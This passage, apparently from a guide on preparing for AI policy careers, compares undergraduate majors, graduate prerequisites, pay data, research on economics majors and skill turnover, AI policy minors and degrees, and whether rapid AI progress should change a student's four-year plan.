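| Economics | Incentives, cost-benefit analysis, regression | How AI systems work, how bills become law | Reviewing regulations, research on jobs and competition, forecasting |
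| Political science | Government institutions, international relations, research design, essay writing | Programming, machine learning, often economics | Congressional offices, agencies, government relations, international agreements |

The table shows typical degrees, and a student's choice of courses can matter as much as the major. At many universities machine learning is optional for computer science students, so some graduate without taking it. Some political science students take several statistics courses, while others take only one course on research methods.

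Mathematics is good preparation for technical research and for doctorates in economics or machine learning, but the degree usually includes little writing and nothing about government. Philosophy students get a lot of practice defining terms and finding weak steps in an argument, which helps with drafting rules. They usually need to add statistics and some technical courses. Electrical engineering is suited to work on chips. History and public policy prepare students for much the same jobs as political science, and public policy degrees often include more economics and statistics.

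### Graduate school prerequisites

US law schools and most policy master's programs accept graduates of any major, though policy programs often prefer applicants with coursework in microeconomics and statistics. Graduate programs in machine learning usually expect multivariable calculus, linear algebra, probability and a lot of programming, and doctoral programs also look for research experience. Economics doctoral programs expect much of the same mathematics, plus real analysis (proof-based calculus).

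A computer science or economics graduate can apply to law or policy school with few or no extra courses, while a political science graduate who wants an economics doctorate may need about six more courses in mathematics alone. This supports 80,000 Hours' view that quantitative majors keep more options open, but the advantage matters only to students who might want a technical graduate degree. Economics majors may also need extra courses for an economics doctorate, because many economics degrees don't include real analysis. A mathematics major may be better preparation for the doctorate.

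### Pay and employment

The available figures on pay and employment by major cover graduates in all kinds of work, of which AI policy is a tiny part. The New York Fed (2026) publishes an annual table for recent graduates, meaning people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The latest version, released in February, uses 2024 data.

Computer science graduates were more likely than average to be unemployed, but those who found work did well. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, reports that their unemployment rate was 7.0%, compared with 4.2% for all majors. Only 19.1% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree, compared with 39.4% for all majors. Their median early-career wage was $87,000, compared with $58,000 overall. Philosophy graduates had lower unemployment, at 5.1%, but 47.1% were underemployed and their median wage was $52,000.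 Part of the unemployment gap may come from computer science graduates who keep looking for a suitable job when others would take any job they could get.

Economics looks more like computer science than political science in these comparisons. Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates*, a blog post on the New York Fed table, lists economics as one of only two majors outside science and engineering among the 15 with the highest early-career pay. Morris, writing for Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, puts economics and computer science among the majors with high unemployment and high earnings, and political science among those with high unemployment and low earnings.

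In more recent figures for all majors combined, 5.2% of recent graduates were unemployed and 42.5% were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the New York Fed's update.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that for new graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from a shift to lower-paying sectors, which *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) identifies as retail and food service. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks that the new research on majors strengthens the case that AI is a cause, but that technology companies' correction of their earlier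 hiring still matters.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared it with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young workers without a degree. The result held even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted in the official unemployment figures. The two findings are compatible, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and losses in a few majors may not show up in an average across all majors.

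Enrollment in computer science fell in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from US colleges. Students seem to be reacting to the harder job market. The drop could mean less competition for technical jobs in 2030, unless the number of those jobs also falls.

### Does studying economics raise pay?

Economics graduates might earn more simply because ambitious students choose economics. In *Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?*, Bleemer and Mehta (2022) separated the effect of the major from the effect of who chooses it, using a rule at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The economics department generally turned away students who averaged below 2.8 in their first two economics courses. Students just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, except that those below it usually couldn't choose the major.

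Bleemer and Mehta studied students who entered between 2008 and 2012. Those who just met the cutoff were 36 percentage points more likely to major in economics, and in 2017 and 2018, at ages 23 to 28, they earned about $8,000 a year more. Only about 36 in every 100 changed major because of the cutoff, so the gain for each of them was about $22,000 ($8,000 divided by 0.36). The wage analysis covered 2,446 students. The abstract gives the gain as 46%, but the full paper reports a rise from $37,000 to just over $59,000, which is closer to 60%.

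This is good evidence that the major raised pay at one university, but it is weak evidence about policy careers. About half the gain came from working in better-paid industries. The economics majors were 25 percentage points more likely to work in finance, insurance, real estate or accounting, and most students near the cutoff had chosen a business version of the degree. These students' usual alternatives were lower-paid subjects such as psychology and sociology, so the study doesn't compare economics with computer science. The wage records also leave out federal jobs and jobs outside California, so a graduate who moved to Washington to work for a federal agency would not appear in them.

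Students in the study who got into the economics major took 13 more economics courses than they otherwise would have and about two more in quantitative methods, but no more overall in subjects taught by mathematics and statistics departments. An economics degree doesn't guarantee the mathematical training that employers or doctoral programs may want.

### How quickly technical skills date

Computer science graduates start on high pay, but the skills their jobs require change quickly. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares almost 23 million online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. Each occupation's score is the sum of the changes, up or down, in the share of adverts listing each skill. If the share listing Python rose from 5% to 25% and the share listing Adobe Flash fell from 10% to zero, those two skills would add about 0.3 to the score.

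Averaged across the jobs that young graduates of each major held, the score was highest for computer science, at 4.06. Social sciences scored 2.98, mathematics and statistics 2.85, and philosophy and public policy both 2.71. In 2019, 47% of adverts for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007, compared with fewer than 20% in law, education and social services.

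The pay advantage of computer science and engineering graduates over other majors also shrinks with age, from about 45% early in their careers to 33% by age 50. Deming and Noray traced this decline to technical jobs rather than technical majors. People with other degrees who worked in technical jobs started with a pay premium of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade. But for computer science and engineering graduates outside technical jobs, the advantage grew over time.

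That last result is mildly encouraging for a computer scientist who wants to work in policy, though it may reflect the abilities of people who choose those majors. The earnings data come from 2009 to 2017, before modern AI coding tools, and compare people of different ages instead of following the same people through their careers. Deming and Noray group economics and political science together, so their results can't help a student choose between the two.

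### Double majors, minors and purpose-built degrees

A double major gives a student two full subjects and the clearest credentials. A second major in economics meets the course requirement for federal economist jobs, while a five-course minor would give only 15 of the 21 economics hours required. But each major may need ten or more courses, so a double major can leave less time for internships.

A minor requires fewer courses than a combined degree, but its name may not show what a student has learned. The *AI Policy Undergraduate Minor* at Syracuse University's Maxwell School takes 18 credits, normally six courses. Students take two courses on AI and society and AI policy, one on policy analysis, one technical course and two electives. The technical course can be in programming, data science or geographic information systems, which is mostly mapping, so a political science student could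 finish the minor without learning to program. A computer science student would get more from it, because most of the required courses cover what their major leaves out.

Duke University's technology policy minor is also a better fit for technical students. The Sanford School of Public Policy opened it to students of any major in June 2026. Its five courses are an introduction to public policy, a course on policy choices as conflicts of values, and three approved electives, one of them at an advanced level. A political science student who wants technical training would have to get it from the electives.

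Purpose-built degrees vary even more. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bachelor of Science in Political Science, Security, and Technology* requires 153 units, or about 17 courses of the usual nine units. Four cover core political science, including one on policy writing, and five cover security and technology. Two cover research design and data science, and about six are electives. The degree requires no computer science course, and the university says it takes a "social science (not technical) approach". The options include cyber conflict, nuclear arms control and a strategist's introduction to AI, but the university lists its course on international AI governance as a future offering.

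A Carnegie Mellon computer science student can add this degree as a second major, but at most four courses can count toward both. That leaves about 13 more courses, although some of them can also meet general education requirements. A few policy courses would fill the largest gaps with much less coursework.

Other universities put more computing in the degree. George Mason University's 120-credit applied computer science degree has a technology policy concentration, which the Schar School's *Technology Policy* describes as a split between computer science and political science. Northeastern University's *BS in Computer Science and Political Science* combines the two subjects and includes co-ops, which are placements similar to paid work. The University at Buffalo's *AI and Policy Analysis* sounds similar but offers only "a few technology classes" alongside its courses on democracy, ethics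 and political systems. Because degrees with similar titles can require different amounts of computing, it helps to compare their required courses first.

There is little evidence that any of these programs leads to AI policy jobs. The universities list careers that graduates might enter, but not how many have entered them. Syracuse advertises that workers with AI skills earn 56% more on average, but that figure isn't about its graduates, since the minor is still recruiting its first students. Northeastern names a recent placement at the National Security Agency, but one example doesn't show how many students get such placements. An applicant could ask each program how many of its graduates work in policy, for which employers, and how many didn't reply to the survey.

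### Five spare courses

A student who has already chosen a major can fill most of its gaps without adding a second major. The table shows how a political science student and a computer science student might each use five electives.

| Student | Course | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Political science | Introductory programming in Python | Running a simple analysis and checking AI-written code |
| Political science | Statistics | Judging how much a sample or test result can show |
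| Political science | Microeconomics | Predicting how companies respond to rules and costs |
| Political science | Econometrics | Separating a policy's effects from other changes |
| Political science | Applied machine learning | Understanding how developers train and test models |
| Computer science | American government | Knowing who can make a decision and how |
| Computer science | Policy writing seminar | Writing short memos for busy officials |
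| Computer science | Microeconomics | Comparing the costs and benefits of a rule |
| Computer science | International relations | Understanding export controls and agreements between countries |
| Computer science | Social science research design | Measuring effects on people as well as on software |

The political science student would need at least two semesters for this plan, because econometrics usually requires statistics and some economics, and machine learning requires programming. Some courses may also require calculus or linear algebra, and a student who has taken neither should choose a machine learning course for non-specialists. All five courses together would give this student about enough technical knowledge to apply for think tank research jobs, but not to build tests for AI models. Someone who has already taken statistics for their major could take computer security instead.

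The computer science student can take the courses in almost any order, but the writing seminar is best taken early because it can produce a writing sample for internship applications. A student more interested in regulation than in foreign policy could replace international relations with administrative law, which covers how agencies make rules and how courts review them. If the political science department teaches four of the five courses, the courses also cover the political science half of the federal requirement for foreign affairs jobs.

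### Should rapid AI progress change a four-year plan?

The main argument for hurrying comes from 80,000 Hours, which warns against long preparation. A student who began college in fall 2026 may graduate after some of the most important decisions about AI have been made.

Others worry more about whether graduates will find work. Fairlie and Wu quote Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who is concerned that young people will find "fewer entry-level openings", and Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who feared unusually high unemployment among 2026 graduates. Fairlie and Wu's own results don't show that rise yet. Even if unemployment does rise, leaving college early wouldn't clearly help, since people without degrees would be competing for the same shrinking number of junior jobs.

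Graduating a semester early saves half a year, but the student may lose time they would have spent on an internship or a published paper. A 120-hour degree takes eight semesters at 15 hours each. To finish in seven, a student has to average about 17 hours, which means an extra course in most semesters. Graduating early is a better option for students with credits from high school or a summer course.

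Leaving without a degree is riskier because it rules out most graduate programs and makes many employers less likely to consider an application, although some federal administrative jobs accept three years of experience instead. A student with a good full-time offer in AI policy could ask for a leave of absence, which would let them take the job and return to college if it doesn't work out. A student without an offer wouldn't need to leave, since they could start looking for a job while still enrolled.

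Rapid AI progress is a better reason for students to change what they study than how long they study. Techstrong.it argues that deciding what to build and checking the result still take a lot of work, even though AI has made code easy to produce. That argument strengthens the case for taking statistics instead of extra programming courses. Rapid progress is also a reason to take an introductory machine learning course in the first or second year, so that students can follow new developments and write about them before graduating.
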